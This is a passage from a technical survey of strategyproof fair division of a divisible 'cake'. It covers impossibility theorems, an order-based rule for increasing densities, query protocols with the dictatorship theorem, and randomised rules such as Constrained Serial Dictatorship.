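The inequality holds exactly when *k* > 2. With *k* = 3, agent 2 can get at most 0.306 and needs 0.333.

#### The case of three heights

With *k* = 2, both sides equal 5/16, so there is no contradiction. Every condition in instance 6 then holds if agent 1 gets half of $X_{11}$ and all of $X_{21}$, and agent 2 gets the other half of $X_{11}$ and all of $X_{22}$.

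Any strategyproof and proportional rule for *k* = 2 would have to choose this division, although both agents would gain from a trade. Agent 1 prefers $X_{11}$ to $X_{21}$ and agent 2 has the opposite preference, but each holds some of the part the other prefers. Such a rule would also have to be wasteful on some profiles. The proof by Bei and colleagues that no non-wasteful rule is strategyproof and envy-free uses only the heights 0, 1/2 and 1.

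Bu and colleagues left the case *k* = 2 open in 2023, and it still appears to be open as of December 2026. In reviewing earlier work, Ma and colleagues cite the positive results for piecewise-uniform densities and the impossibility for piecewise-constant ones, but no result for the case in between.

The argument fails for *k* = 2 because the middle height, 1/2, is too large. If we replace 1/*k* and (*k* − 1)/*k* by any heights *u* and *w* between 0 and 1, then agent 2 in instance 6 needs 1/4 + *w*/8 but can get at most 1/4 + *uw*/4. These conflict whenever *u* < 1/2, regardless of *w*, so *u* and *w* can be the same height. The three heights 0, 1/3 and 1 are therefore enough for the impossibility. (This is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.) The six instances exclude a rule if and only if agents can value some wanted cake more than twice as much as other wanted cake.

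The agents in this version are not hungry, because some of their heights are zero. The impossibility also holds for hungry agents on a finer scale. With ε = 0.1, the original proof uses only the heights 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which are all available when *k* = 10.

### A rule for increasing densities

Restricting the shape of the densities works better than restricting the number of heights. Bu and colleagues give a deterministic rule for any number of agents whose densities are nondecreasing step functions with any number of heights. The rule is strategyproof and envy-free, and it allocates the whole cake.

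The agents take turns in a fixed order. When an agent's turn comes, let *m* be the number of agents who have no cake yet, including her:

1. Cut every remaining interval of cake at the breakpoints she reports.
2. Give her the leftmost 1/*m* of each resulting interval.
3. Leave the rest for the agents after her.

The last agent has *m* = 1 and takes everything that remains.

Suppose there are two agents, and agent 1's density is 1 on [0, 1/2) and 3 on [1/2, 1]. She values the whole cake at 2. If she reports truthfully, the rule cuts at 1/2 and gives her [0, 1/4) and [1/2, 3/4), which are worth 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. If she hides the breakpoint, she gets [0, 1/2), which is worth 1/2. If she reports a breakpoint at 3/4 instead of 1/2, she gets [0, 3/8) and [3/4, 7/8), which are worth 3/4.

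Under the equal-split rule, agents whose slices lie further to the right can gain by hiding upward steps. Under this rule, every agent takes the left end of what she finds. Her breakpoints don't affect the agents before her, so the rule uses fewer slices. With ten agents and twenty breakpoints each, the equal-split rule can hand out 2,010 slices, while this rule hands out at most 1,090.

#### Why no agent gains by lying

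An agent cannot change the cake *U* that remains when her turn comes, because the earlier agents' pieces depend only on their own reports and those of the agents before them. Her report affects only where the rule cuts *U* before she takes her share, and the reported heights matter only through the breakpoints.

Agent $i$ gets the leftmost 1/*m* of each interval, whatever breakpoints she reports. Her true density never falls, so this piece is worth at most 1/*m* of the interval's value to her. Summing over the intervals, she gets at most $V_i(U)/m$ from any report. If she reports truthfully, her density is constant on each interval, so she gets exactly $V_i(U)/m$.

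Only the upper bound uses monotonicity. If there were two agents and agent 1's density had height 3 on the left half and height 1 on the right, she would still get 1 out of 2 by reporting honestly, but she would get the left half, worth 3/2, by hiding the breakpoint.

Bu and colleagues either forbid agents to report a density that decreases anywhere or have the rule convert such a report to an increasing one. The argument doesn't depend on this precaution, because the false report can have any shape.

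#### Why no agent envies another

When an honest agent *j* takes her turn, with *m* agents remaining including her, she takes 1/*m* of each interval on which her density is constant. The next agent takes 1/(*m* − 1) of what is left of that interval, which is again 1/*m* of the whole, and each agent after that also gets 1/*m* of the whole. Later breakpoints may cut the interval further, but each agent takes the same fraction of every part. All later agents therefore get the same length of each interval as agent *j*, and she doesn't envy them because she values each interval uniformly. This half of the proof works for densities of any shape.

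The argument uses monotonicity when agent *j* compares herself with an earlier agent *i*. By the same counting, agent *j* eventually gets the same length as agent *i* from each interval that the rule formed at agent *i*'s turn. Agent *i* took the left end, so everything agent *j* gets from that interval lies further right, where her density is at least as high. She therefore values her own piece at least as much as agent *i*'s. The rule is also proportional, because it allocates the whole cake.

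Without monotonicity, this comparison can fail badly. If agent 1 has a flat density, she takes the left half. If agent 2's density has height 3 on the left half and 1 on the right half, she then gets only a quarter of her value.

#### Where the impossibility proof stops

The rule makes the same choices as the six-instance proof as long as the densities are increasing. It gives two agents with flat densities the left and right halves, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The densities of instances 2 and 3 are increasing too, and in instance 3 agent 1 gets the first and third quarters of the cake, as the proof requires. In instance 4, however, agent 1's density would have to be 1 on the first quarter and close to zero on the second. No agent with an increasing density can report that, so the proof cannot continue.

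### The price of the rule

The rule is not Pareto optimal, and no fair strategyproof rule for monotone densities can be. The rule also treats agents differently depending on their place in the order.

Suppose one agent has heights 1 and 3 on the two halves, as above, and the other has a flat density. If the agent with two heights goes first, both agents get half of their value. If the agent with the flat density goes first, she takes [0, 1/2), which is still half of her value, and the other agent gets [1/2, 1], which is worth 1.5 out of 2. The second order raises the share of the agent with two heights from 50% to 75% without reducing the other's.

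The first agent always gets exactly 1/*n* of her total value, the least that proportionality allows, while later agents may get more. With two agents, going second is never worse than going first, even though the rule does not use the second agent's report. The rule is strategyproof and envy-free under every order, so the organiser could draw the order by lot, but the agents would still fare differently after the draw.

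Bu and colleagues stress that their rule works only because it depends on the order of the agents. They cite Bei and colleagues' impossibility theorem for anonymous rules, which holds even when each agent wants only an interval [0, $x_i$]. Such an agent's density drops from one to zero at $x_i$, so the theorem already applies to decreasing densities, and reflecting the cake extends it to increasing ones.

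The theorem covers only rules that allocate the whole cake, which is why the rule of Chen and colleagues can be anonymous. It leaves open whether a fair, anonymous and strategyproof rule that may discard cake exists for all monotone densities. It also doesn't cover hungry agents, since its proof depends on who gets the cake that neither agent wants.

Another drawback is that each agent may get many separate slices. Bhattacharya and Khare's theorem on single intervals shows that a designer cannot avoid this without giving up one of the rule's other properties. They note that a density with height 1/(2*c*) on [0, *c*] and height 1/(2(1 − *c*)) on [*c*, 1] has its balanced cut at *c*. This density is increasing whenever *c* is at least 1/2, so the values *c* = 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 give three increasing densities with at most one breakpoint each. Even if agents can have only these three densities,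 no strategyproof and envy-free rule can divide the whole cake between two agents and give each a single interval.

### How natural monotone densities are

Bu and colleagues give the example of advertising slots on a web page. Every advertiser prefers the top of the page to the bottom, some much more strongly than others. Their densities fall down the page, so the mirrored rule applies, and each advertiser takes the bottom 1/*m* of every interval. The rule suits these preferences, but the pieces may be unusable, since an advertisement is useless if it is spread over several thin strips.

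Machine time is easier to split. In the deadline example of Bei and colleagues, each agent's density falls once, to zero, at her deadline. If a user also prefers earlier hours to later ones before her deadline, her density has several downward steps. The mirrored rule still covers her, but rules for piecewise-uniform densities do not.

Monotonicity is much less plausible for land, where one person may want the lake and another the road. All agents' densities must also be monotone in the same direction.

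Small departures from monotonicity weaken the rule's guarantees only slightly. Suppose an agent's true density lies between some increasing density and 1.05 times that density, and the rule accepts reports of any shape. The leftmost 1/*m* of an interval is then worth at most 5% more to her than 1/*m* of the interval's value, so no lie raises her value by more than 5%. By the same reasoning, she values any other agent's piece at most 1.05 times as much as her own.

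The rule also extends to densities that rise and fall together. If everyone agrees that broadcast time becomes more valuable until eight in the evening and less valuable afterwards, the organiser can cut the day at eight, then use the original rule for the part before and the mirrored rule for the part after. Each agent's values for the two parts add up, and her report about one part does not affect how the other is divided, so the combined rule is still strategyproof and envy-free.

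This no longer works if each agent has her own private peak. Under the rule for increasing densities, such an agent could gain by hiding a downward step. Bhattacharya and Khare cite work by Wang and Wu and by Bhardwaj and colleagues on single-peaked densities, but Bu and colleagues leave open which classes of step functions permit a strategyproof and proportional rule.

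## Rules that ask questions instead of taking full reports

Under all the rules so far, each agent reports a complete density at the start. In classical procedures such as cut-and-choose, agents instead answer questions about particular pieces, so these procedures also work for densities that nobody could write down. But agents who answer questions in turn have more ways to lie than agents who each submit one sealed report.

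### Two kinds of question

The standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows two kinds of question, called queries:

- In an *evaluation query*, the organiser names an interval and an agent states her value for it.
- In a *cut query*, the organiser names a starting point *x* and a value *r*, and an agent marks the leftmost point *y* for which [*x*, *y*] is worth *r* to her.

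A *query protocol* specifies which question to ask next, given the answers so far, and how to allocate the cake at the end. Cut-and-choose needs only two queries: a cut query for agent 1, who halves the cake, and an evaluation query for agent 2 about the left-hand piece.

A finite number of answers cannot in general reveal an agent's breakpoints, because the organiser learns only what the intervals between certain points are worth to the agent. Within such an interval, the agent's density could be flat, or it could be zero in one part and higher elsewhere. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) uses this to show that query protocols cannot always find a non-wasteful allocation, even for piecewise-uniform densities. Queries therefore cannot reproduce the rule of Chen and colleagues.

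A full-report rule can simulate any query protocol, because the organiser can work out from the reported densities how honest agents would have answered. If honesty is always best in the protocol, it is also best under the full-report rule that simulates it, so impossibility theorems for full reports also apply to query protocols. The theorem of Bu and colleagues therefore implies that no deterministic query protocol for two agents is both strategyproof and proportional, however many queries it uses.

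### Why answering in turn makes lying easier

In a query protocol with public answers, an agent's lie can change how the others answer later, which cannot happen with sealed reports. Strategyproofness then requires honest answers to be best against every strategy the others might follow, including strategies that depend on the answers they have heard.

Bei and colleagues show that it matters whether agents can see earlier reports. In their model, agents still report complete densities, but publicly and one after another. They prove that no deterministic rule of this kind is strategyproof and envy-free, even for two agents. This result does not need the extra condition, such as non-wastefulness, that their theorem for sealed reports required.

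Suppose agent 1 reports first. If both agents report flat densities, an envy-free rule gives each of them half the length of the cake, $A_1$ to agent 1 and $A_2$ to agent 2. Now suppose agent 1 values only $A_1$, while agent 2 has density 1 on $A_1$ and 1/2 on $A_2$. If both are honest, agent 2 needs at least half of her total value of 3/4. All of $A_2$ is worth only 1/4 to her, so she must get a length of at least 1/8 from $A_1$. That leaves agent 1 a length of at most 3/8 from $A_1$.

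Suppose agent 2 plans to report a flat density if agent 1 does, and to report honestly otherwise. Agent 1 can then get all of $A_1$, a length of 1/2, by reporting a flat density. Reporting honestly is not her best reply to this plan, so the rule is not strategyproof.

The plan is bad for agent 2. After a flat report from agent 1, it gets her only $A_2$, worth 1/4, while an honest report would have got her at least 3/8. But strategyproofness must hold even when opponents harm themselves. The later theorem of Bu and colleagues also implies this result, since a rule that is strategyproof with public reports is strategyproof with sealed ones. Letting agent 2 react to agent 1's report makes the proof much shorter, since it needs two profiles instead of six.

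Some rules for smaller classes remain strategyproof when reports are public. Under the rule for increasing densities, no agent's piece depends on the reports of agents who come after her in the order. If the agents report in that order, later agents' reactions to her report can't affect her piece. The proof by Bei and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the rule gives agent 1 the left half of a flat cake, and no agent with an increasing density wants only the left half.

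### No bounded protocol is envy-free and strategyproof

Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia (2013), in *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends*, proved the first impossibility theorem for strategyproof query protocols. For any number of agents *n* ≥ 2, no strategyproof protocol always finds an envy-free allocation within a number of queries that depends only on *n*. Menon and Larson describe the result as holding for step functions even if the number of queries may also grow with the total number of breakpoints.

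Bounded envy-free protocols exist for honest agents. The one Aziz published in November 2026 needs only a polynomial number of queries, but it assumes that agents answer truthfully. Its bound depends only on *n*, so the theorem of Kurokawa and colleagues applies to it, as it would to any faster protocol of this kind. On some profiles, an agent can gain by answering falsely.

### The dictatorship theorem

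Brânzei and Miltersen, in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (2015), removed the limit on the number of queries and replaced envy-freeness with a much weaker demand. Their theorem concerns protocols that cut the cake only at points the agents have marked:

*In any deterministic, strategyproof query protocol for hungry agents, at least one agent gets no cake when everyone answers honestly. With two agents, the same agent always gets the whole cake.*

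In this version of the model, the theorem implies the result of Kurokawa and colleagues, because a hungry agent with no cake envies anyone who has some.

With three agents, a protocol need not have a dictator. *Computational Fair Division* (Brânzei, 2015) gives an example in which agent 1 cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, agent 2 takes the piece she prefers, and agent 3 gets the other. Agent 1 gets nothing whatever she does, agent 2 has no reason to choose the worse piece, and agent 3 answers no questions.

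The theorem fails if agents need not be hungry. In one counterexample, agent 2 marks the leftmost point *y* for which [0, *y*] contains everything she wants. She gets [0, *y*] and agent 1 gets the rest. This is strategyproof because agent 2 gets all her value by being honest and agent 1 is asked nothing. If agent 2 is hungry, *y* = 1 and she takes the whole cake, but if she wants only the left half, agent 1 gets the right half.

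Brânzei's example for this point doesn't work, because agent 1 can gain by cutting dishonestly. The rule asks agent 1 to cut the cake into two pieces she values equally. Agent 2 then gets the whole cake unless one piece is worthless to agent 2, in which case agent 1 gets that piece. Suppose agent 1 has a uniform density and agent 2 values only [0, 0.3]. By cutting at 0.3 instead of 0.5, agent 1 raises her value from 0.5 to 0.7.

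#### The proof

The proof shows that a strategyproof protocol never gives every hungry agent some cake when all agents answer honestly. This is the theorem itself for three or more agents, but the two-agent case first requires a further argument about dictatorship.

1. **With two agents, a strategyproof protocol without a dictator always shares the cake.** Suppose agent 1 gets everything when the densities are $v_1$ and $v_2$, but not when they are $v_1'$ and $v_2'$. With $v_1'$ and $v_2$, agent 1 must get everything, since she could get it by answering as if her density were $v_1$. But agent 2 then gets nothing, and could get some cake by answering as if her density were $v_2'$. The protocol is therefore not strategyproof.

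2. **The positions of the marks can be made irrelevant.** Take a strategyproof protocol with an honest outcome *X* in which everyone gets some cake. The organiser can run it with invented positions for the marks, keeping their left-to-right order. As long as the answers still allow the protocol to reach *X*, the organiser invents the positions that lead there. The allocation now depends only on the order of the marks and the values the agents state. The new protocol is still strategyproof, because any profitable lie would also have worked in the original.

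3. **The agent who makes the first mark can gain by lying.** Call her agent 1, and let *w* be her value for her piece in *X*. She doesn't get the whole cake, so *w* is below 1. Her piece includes an interval between two neighbouring marks, or between a mark and an end of the cake. Since positions don't matter, there are other densities that lead to the same allocation order with the marks elsewhere. Choose them so that this interval covers nearly the whole cake and is worth more than *w* by agent 1's original density. Suppose the other agents answer honestly unless her first mark fits the new densities, in which case they answer as if they had those densities too. Agent 1 then gets more than *w* by lying.

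Cut-and-choose shows how the last step works. Suppose agent 1 has a flat density and agent 2 values the left half at 0.4. If both are honest, agent 1 marks 0.5, agent 2 answers that the left piece is worth 0.4, and agent 1 gets that piece. If agent 1 instead marks 0.99 and agent 2 still answers 0.4, agent 1 again gets the left piece, which is now [0, 0.99]. Agent 2's answer would be honest only if the last hundredth of the cake held 60% of her total value.

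As in the proof by Bei and colleagues, the other agents may harm themselves by reacting this way. The theorem therefore shows that honesty cannot be best against every possible reaction unless somebody gets nothing. It doesn't show that an agent could profit by lying to opponents who always answer honestly. Brânzei concludes that the standard query model is poorly suited to strategic agents. The proof applies only to deterministic protocols, and Brânzei and Miltersen found randomised protocols that avoid the theorem's conclusion.

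### Why a query protocol cannot hand out fixed lengths

When agents report their full valuations, a rule can give each of *n* hungry agents a fixed interval of length 1/*n*. This rule is strategyproof and gives every agent some cake.

This is consistent with the dictatorship theorem, which covers only protocols that cut where an agent has made a mark. It therefore doesn't cover a protocol that hands out the same intervals without asking any questions. The organiser can't ask an agent to mark 1/2, because a cut query specifies the value of a piece, not the position of the cut. When asked to halve the cake by value, an agent with a flat density marks 1/2, but an agent who cares mostly about the left end marks a point much further left.

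Many authors use a more permissive model that also lets the organiser cut at points it chooses. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (2026), for instance, allows cuts at any specified coordinate because lengths are public. Brânzei points out that in the permissive version, giving agent 1 the left half and agent 2 the right half is a strategyproof protocol without a dictator.

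The choice of version sometimes does not matter for query efficiency. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected $\varepsilon$-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) notes that, for a fixed number of agents, approximate envy-freeness is achievable with a number of queries polylogarithmic in the required precision either in both versions or in neither. The choice does matter for incentives, because it determines whether the dictatorship theorem holds.

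Which version is realistic depends on the cake. Someone dividing server time can use a clock to cut the day at noon without asking the agents anything. The restricted version fits an organiser who cannot measure the cake and knows it only through the agents' answers.

### Turning a full-report rule into questions

Query protocols cannot find breakpoints exactly, but they can approximate a step function if they know how many breakpoints it may have. Menon and Larson use this to translate full-report rules into query protocols. Suppose every agent's density has at most *k* breakpoints, and choose a tolerance ε. With the value of the whole cake set to 1, the organiser proceeds as follows:

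1. Ask each agent to mark successive cells from left to right, each worth ε/(2*k*) to her. This takes at most ⌊2*k*/ε⌋ cut queries per agent.
2. Treat her density as flat within each cell.
3. Apply the full-report rule to the resulting step functions.

The estimate is exact in every cell without a true breakpoint inside. At most *k* cells contain one, and each is worth at most ε/(2*k*), so the estimated value of any piece is wrong by at most ε/2. If the full-report rule is strategyproof, an agent can gain at most ε by lying, because the estimate may understate the value of lying and overstate the value of honesty, each by up to ε/2. Similarly, if the full-report rule is proportional or envy-free, that property still holds with an error of at most ε.

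For example, with *k* = 3 and ε = 0.01, each agent marks cells worth 1/600 of the cake to her. The fixed grid of 600 equal-length cells needed a limit on the heights of the densities. This rule doesn't, because each agent's cells have equal value to her, so she divides a high, narrow peak into many short cells.

The bound on gains from lying assumes that one agent's lie does not change the other agents' answers, as with sealed reports. The organiser can ensure this by questioning the agents privately, because the questions to each agent do not depend on the others' answers. If the answers were public, later agents could react to a lie, and the bound might fail.

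For two agents and all step functions, there is no strategyproof and proportional rule to translate. For increasing densities there is one, and the method works because averaging an increasing density over successive cells leaves it increasing. With at most three breakpoints and 600 private questions per agent, two agents can therefore each be sure of 49% of the cake's value, and neither can gain more than 1% by lying. (This is a direct consequence of the two results, not a published theorem.)

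Menon and Larson also suggest using the link in reverse to prove impossibility theorems. If, for some *k* and ε, no query protocol is strategyproof and proportional to within ε, then no full-report rule has both properties exactly. This could help with three or more agents, where it is still unknown whether such a rule exists. The dictatorship theorem does not settle that case, because the translated protocols question agents privately, cut wherever the full-report rule requires and allow small gains from lying.

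## What randomised rules achieve

The simplest randomised rule picks one agent at random and gives her the whole cake. It asks for no reports, so nobody can gain by lying. It is fair before the draw, because each of the *n* agents has a 1/*n* chance of getting everything, but it leaves all but one of them with nothing. Chen and colleagues argue that the final allocation should be fair, since fairness still matters to people after the draw. They therefore require every outcome to be proportional and envy-free, and ask only that no agent can gain on average by lying.

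Under a randomised rule *M*, the piece an agent gets depends partly on chance. The rule is strategyproof in expectation if, for every agent *i*, all densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and every alternative report $f_i'$,

$$\mathbb E\big[V_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i,\dots,f_n))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[V_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i',\dots,f_n))\big].$$

The expectation is over the rule's own random draw. The inequality must still hold whatever the other agents report, but a lie may benefit an agent in some outcomes as long as it doesn't raise that agent's expected value.

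### Equal-value pieces assigned at random

Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, and Chen and colleagues independently found a rule that meets these requirements for any number of agents:

1. Use the reports to divide the whole cake into *n* pieces, each worth exactly 1/*n* of the cake to every agent.
2. Assign the pieces to the agents at random, with every assignment equally likely.

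An honest agent values all the pieces equally, so she gets exactly 1/*n* of her value and envies nobody, whatever the draw and whatever the others report. If she lies, the rule may choose pieces $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that she values unequally. But she still gets each of them with probability 1/*n*, so her expected value is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac1n\,V_i(X_j)=\frac1n\,V_i([0,1]).$$

No report can change this number, so the rule is strategyproof in expectation. The same argument works for any division of the whole cake into *n* pieces. The pieces need to have equal values only so that every outcome is fair.

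Jerzy Neyman proved in 1946 that such a division always exists, but his proof does not show how to find it. For step functions, the equal-split rule produces one. Chen and colleagues also give a construction for piecewise-linear densities. They cut each interval on which all densities are linear into 2*n* parts of equal length, then pair the leftmost part with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Each agent values all *n* pairs equally.

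#### Why hiding a breakpoint no longer pays

For step functions, this rule is the equal-split rule with the agents in random order. In the earlier example, agent 1 has density 1 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half, while agent 2 reports a flat density. Under the fixed order, agent 1 always got the left-hand slices, so she gained by hiding her breakpoint. Under the random order, she gets the left-hand or the right-hand slices with equal probability.

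| Breakpoint agent 1 reports | Value of the left-hand slices to her | Value of the right-hand slices to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (honest) | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3/4 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| 1/4 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 3/8 |

Each lie makes one piece better and the other worse by the same amount. Gains and losses also cancel with ten agents when agent 1 has density 1 on the first tenth of the cake and 1/2 elsewhere. If she and the others all report a flat density, she gets a piece worth 0.1 to her with probability 1/10 and one worth 0.05 otherwise. Her average is 0.055, the same as she gets by reporting honestly.

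A lie never changes an agent's expected value, so an agent who cares only about that value has no positive reason to be honest either. But Mossel and Tamuz point out that honesty removes all risk. An honest agent is certain to get 1/*n*, while the lies in the table replace a certain 3/8 with a gamble.

#### Fewer slices

The rule can use any equal-value division, so it need not give everyone a slice of every interval. With two agents, two cuts are enough. Suppose the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent, and a window slides along it from the left end, changing width so that agent 1 always values it at 1/2, until it covers the complement of its starting position. If agent 2 values the window at *v* at the start, she values it at 1 − *v* at the end, so at some point she values it at exactly 1/2.

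For the agents with densities 2, 1, 0 and a flat density, that window is the middle half of the cake.

Mossel and Tamuz also adapt the rule to indivisible units, such as a day of server time allocated in whole minutes. The organiser puts two minutes in the same group if each user values both equally, splits every group evenly at random and gives out any leftover minutes by lot. Suppose two users rate each minute 1, 2 or 3. There are at most nine groups, each with at most one leftover minute, so an honest user falls short of an equal split by at most 9 × 3/2 = 13.5 points. Half the day is worth at least 720 points to her, so she always gets at least 98% of her fair share.

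#### The cost of equal values

Every honest agent gets exactly 1/*n* of the cake's value to her, however much the agents' preferences differ. If one agent wants only the left half of the cake and the other wants only the right half, each gets half of what she wants, even though both could have had all of it. This happens because the rule uses the reports only to make the pieces equal in value, not to give agents the pieces they want.

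### Giving everyone more than 1/*n*

Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier proved that whenever at least two agents value the cake differently, some division gives every agent more than 1/*n*. Mossel and Tamuz asked whether a strategyproof rule can achieve this.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can give every agent exactly 1/*n* of the cake's value when all reports are the same and more than 1/*n* otherwise. Let all agents report the same density *f*, and let $C_1$ be agent 1's piece. Now suppose agent 1 values only $C_1$, while the others still report *f*. She could get all of $C_1$ by reporting *f*, so a strategyproof rule must also give her all of it when she is honest. The other *n* − 1 agents value the rest of the cake at exactly (*n* − 1)/*n*, so they cannot all get more than 1/*n*. This proof works for any number of agents, whereas Bu and colleagues' theorem that no deterministic rule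 is both strategyproof and proportional covers only two.

Mossel and Tamuz's randomised rule makes the agents an offer:

1. Draw a division $C_1,\dots,C_n$ at random, without looking at the reports.
2. If every agent's report values her own piece above 1/*n*, hand out these pieces.
3. Otherwise, use the equal-value rule.

Each agent in effect has a veto over the offer. If anyone uses it, every agent's expected value is 1/*n* of the cake, whatever she reported. Her best strategy is therefore to accept pieces worth more than 1/*n* and veto the rest, which is what an honest report does. An honest agent's expected value is at least 1/*n*, and it is higher whenever no one vetoes the offer.

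Suppose the rule draws a single cut at a uniformly random point *t*, then tosses a coin to decide who gets which side. Agent 1 has densities 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 has a flat density. Both accept only if agent 1 gets the left side and *t* lies between 1/4 and 1/2, which happens with probability 1/8. Each of them then gets 5/8 on average, so the expected value for each is

$$\frac78\cdot\frac12+\frac18\cdot\frac58=\frac{33}{64}\approx 0.516.$$

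If two agents are both indifferent between the two sides of the same cut, no single cut gives each of them more than half, even if their densities differ. Mossel and Tamuz therefore draw from all divisions into finitely many intervals with rational endpoints, giving each division a positive probability. If some division gives everyone more than 1/*n*, moving its cuts slightly to rational points can preserve this property, so the draw has a positive chance of finding such a division.

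The proof shows only that the expected gain is positive, and it may be tiny. Drawing again after a veto would raise the chance of agreement, but the rule would no longer be strategyproof. In the example, an agent who vetoed the first offer could then expect 0.516 instead of 0.5, so agent 1 would gain by pretending that pieces worth just over half were worth less than half.

With three or more agents, an accepted offer can also leave someone envious. An agent who values her piece at 0.4 of the whole cake accepts it, even if she values another agent's piece at 0.5.

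### Constrained Serial Dictatorship

To match pieces with tastes, Aziz and Ye begin with a different rule, in which the agents choose in random order and each takes her most valuable remaining piece of length 1/*n*. Nobody can gain by lying, because an agent's report cannot change what is left when her turn comes. This requires the rule to break ties between an agent's best pieces without using later agents' reports. But an agent late in the order may find that everything she wants is gone.

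Their Constrained Serial Dictatorship averages over the orders instead of picking one:

1. Work out what every agent would take under each of the *n*! possible orders.
2. Cut the cake at all reported breakpoints and at all the cuts made in step 1.
3. Give each agent a share of every resulting interval equal to the fraction of orders in which she would take that interval.
4. To place the shares, pick a random point in each interval and lay them out one after another from there, continuing at the left end of the interval after reaching the right end.

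In Aziz and Ye's example with two agents, agent 1 likes [0, 0.1] best, then [0.5, 1]. Agent 2 likes all of [0.3, 1] equally. To compare values, suppose agent 1 puts half her value on each of her two intervals, and neither agent values any other part of the cake.

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses first | [0, 0.1] and [0.6, 1] | [0.1, 0.6] | 0.9 | 0.429 |
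| Agent 2 chooses first | [0, 0.3] and [0.8, 1] | [0.3, 0.8] | 0.7 | 0.714 |
| Average of both orders | [0, 0.1], [0.8, 1] and half of [0.1, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.8] | [0.3, 0.6] and the other halves | 0.8 | 0.571 |

If the rule picked one order at random, agent 2 would get less than half her value for the cake whenever agent 1 chose first. Averaging gives both agents more than half in every outcome, while the equal-value rule would give each exactly half.

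#### Why the shares need random placement

Aziz and Ye show that agents can manipulate the rule if it places the shares in a fixed way. Suppose both agents claim to want [0, 0.5]. Whoever chooses first takes it and the other gets [0.5, 1], so averaged over the two orders, each agent's share is half of each interval. Suppose the fixed placement gives agent 2 the piece [0.25, 0.75]. If that is exactly what she wants, her false claim gets her all of it.

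An agent who wants [0.25, 0.75] and says so gets all of [0.5, 0.75] but only half of [0.25, 0.5], which is 75% of what she wants. Without random placement, she can get everything she wants by claiming to want [0, 0.5]. With random placement, the same lie gets her half of each interval on average, or 50% of what she wants.

Random placement makes every point of an interval equally likely to fall in an agent's share. If her share is a third of the interval, she gets on average a third of its value to her, wherever her true breakpoints lie. Her expected value from any report is therefore the same as if the rule had picked one order at random. Honest reporting is best for her under each order, so it is also best on average.

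#### What an honest agent gets

Before the draw, no agent can raise her expected value by lying. After it, every honest agent has at least 1/*n* of her value. To see why, sort the cake by an agent's density and divide it into *n* layers of length 1/*n*, from the most to the least valuable. If *k* agents choose before her, they take a total length of *k*/*n*. At least a length of 1/*n* is then left of her best *k* + 1 layers, so she can take a piece worth at least as much as layer *k* + 1. Over all orders she comes equally often in every position, so her average is at least

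$$\frac1n\big(\text{value of layer }1+\dots+\text{value of layer }n\big)=\frac1n\,V_i([0,1]).$$

Her value does not even depend on the draw, since her density is constant on every interval that the rule divides. Unlike the equal-value rule, this rule is also *unanimous*, meaning that if the agents' favourite pieces of length 1/*n* do not overlap, each agent gets her favourite.

The allocation is always envy-free with two agents but may not be with three. Aziz and Ye give an example in which agent 1 wants the left and middle thirds of the cake, agent 2 the left and right, and agent 3 the middle and right. Depending on how the rule breaks ties, agent 1 can receive exactly 1/3 of her total value while valuing agent 3's piece at 5/12.

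The rule isn't Pareto optimal either, and two agents can both gain by lying together. Suppose agent 1 values the four quarters of the cake at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 3, 4, 1 and 2. Both want the first two quarters most, so each gets half of every quarter, worth 5. If agent 1 claims to prefer the third quarter to the second, and agent 2 claims to prefer the fourth to the first, agent 1 gets the first and third quarters and agent 2 gets the other two, so each receives a piece they value at 6.

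#### The number of orders

With two agents, the rule runs in polynomial time because there are only two orders of the agents. There are 3,628,800 orders for ten agents and more than two quintillion for twenty.

The proof of proportionality only requires each agent to come equally often in every position, so the *n* rotations of a single order are enough. For three agents, these are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and ten agents need only ten orders. Averaging over the rotations keeps the rule strategyproof in expectation, proportional in every outcome and unanimous. This follows directly from the proof but is not a published theorem. However, two agents with identical densities may get different values, because one of them comes before the other in most of the rotations. The original rule always gives such agents equal values.

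### Honesty on average and honesty in every outcome

Chen and colleagues also define a stricter condition. A randomised rule is *universally truthful* if no agent can gain by lying, even when she knows how the draw will turn out. Such a rule picks a deterministic strategyproof rule at random and uses it to divide the cake. Two examples are giving the whole cake to a random agent and letting the agents choose in a random order.

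The equal-value rule is also a lottery over deterministic rules, but agents can manipulate each of those rules. In the table of hidden breakpoints, agent 1 gains an eighth from the flat report under one order and loses an eighth under the other. The gain and loss cancel on average, so she has no reason to lie under the lottery.

For two agents, no universally truthful rule is proportional in every outcome. Such a rule would be a lottery over deterministic strategyproof rules, and each of these would have to be proportional on all profiles, since any allocation it produced would be a possible outcome. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule for two agents is both strategyproof and proportional. Their stronger theorem excludes even 0.974031-proportionality in every outcome.

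If the lottery includes finitely many rules, each with positive probability, some profile has a positive chance of an unfair outcome. This may not hold for a lottery over infinitely many rules that each have probability zero. Each rule still gives an unfair outcome on some profile, but these profiles may differ between rules, so the chance of an unfair outcome could be zero on every profile.

| Rule | Lying never pays | Honest agent's share in every outcome | Honest agent's expected share |
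|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to a random agent | In any outcome | May be nothing | 1/*n* |
| Random order, best piece of length 1/*n* | In any outcome | May be nothing | At least 1/*n* |
| Equal-value pieces at random | On average | Exactly 1/*n* | 1/*n* |
| Random offer, then equal-value pieces | On average | At least 1/*n* | More than 1/*n* if honest valuations differ |
| Constrained Serial Dictatorship | On average | At least 1/*n* | At least 1/*n* |

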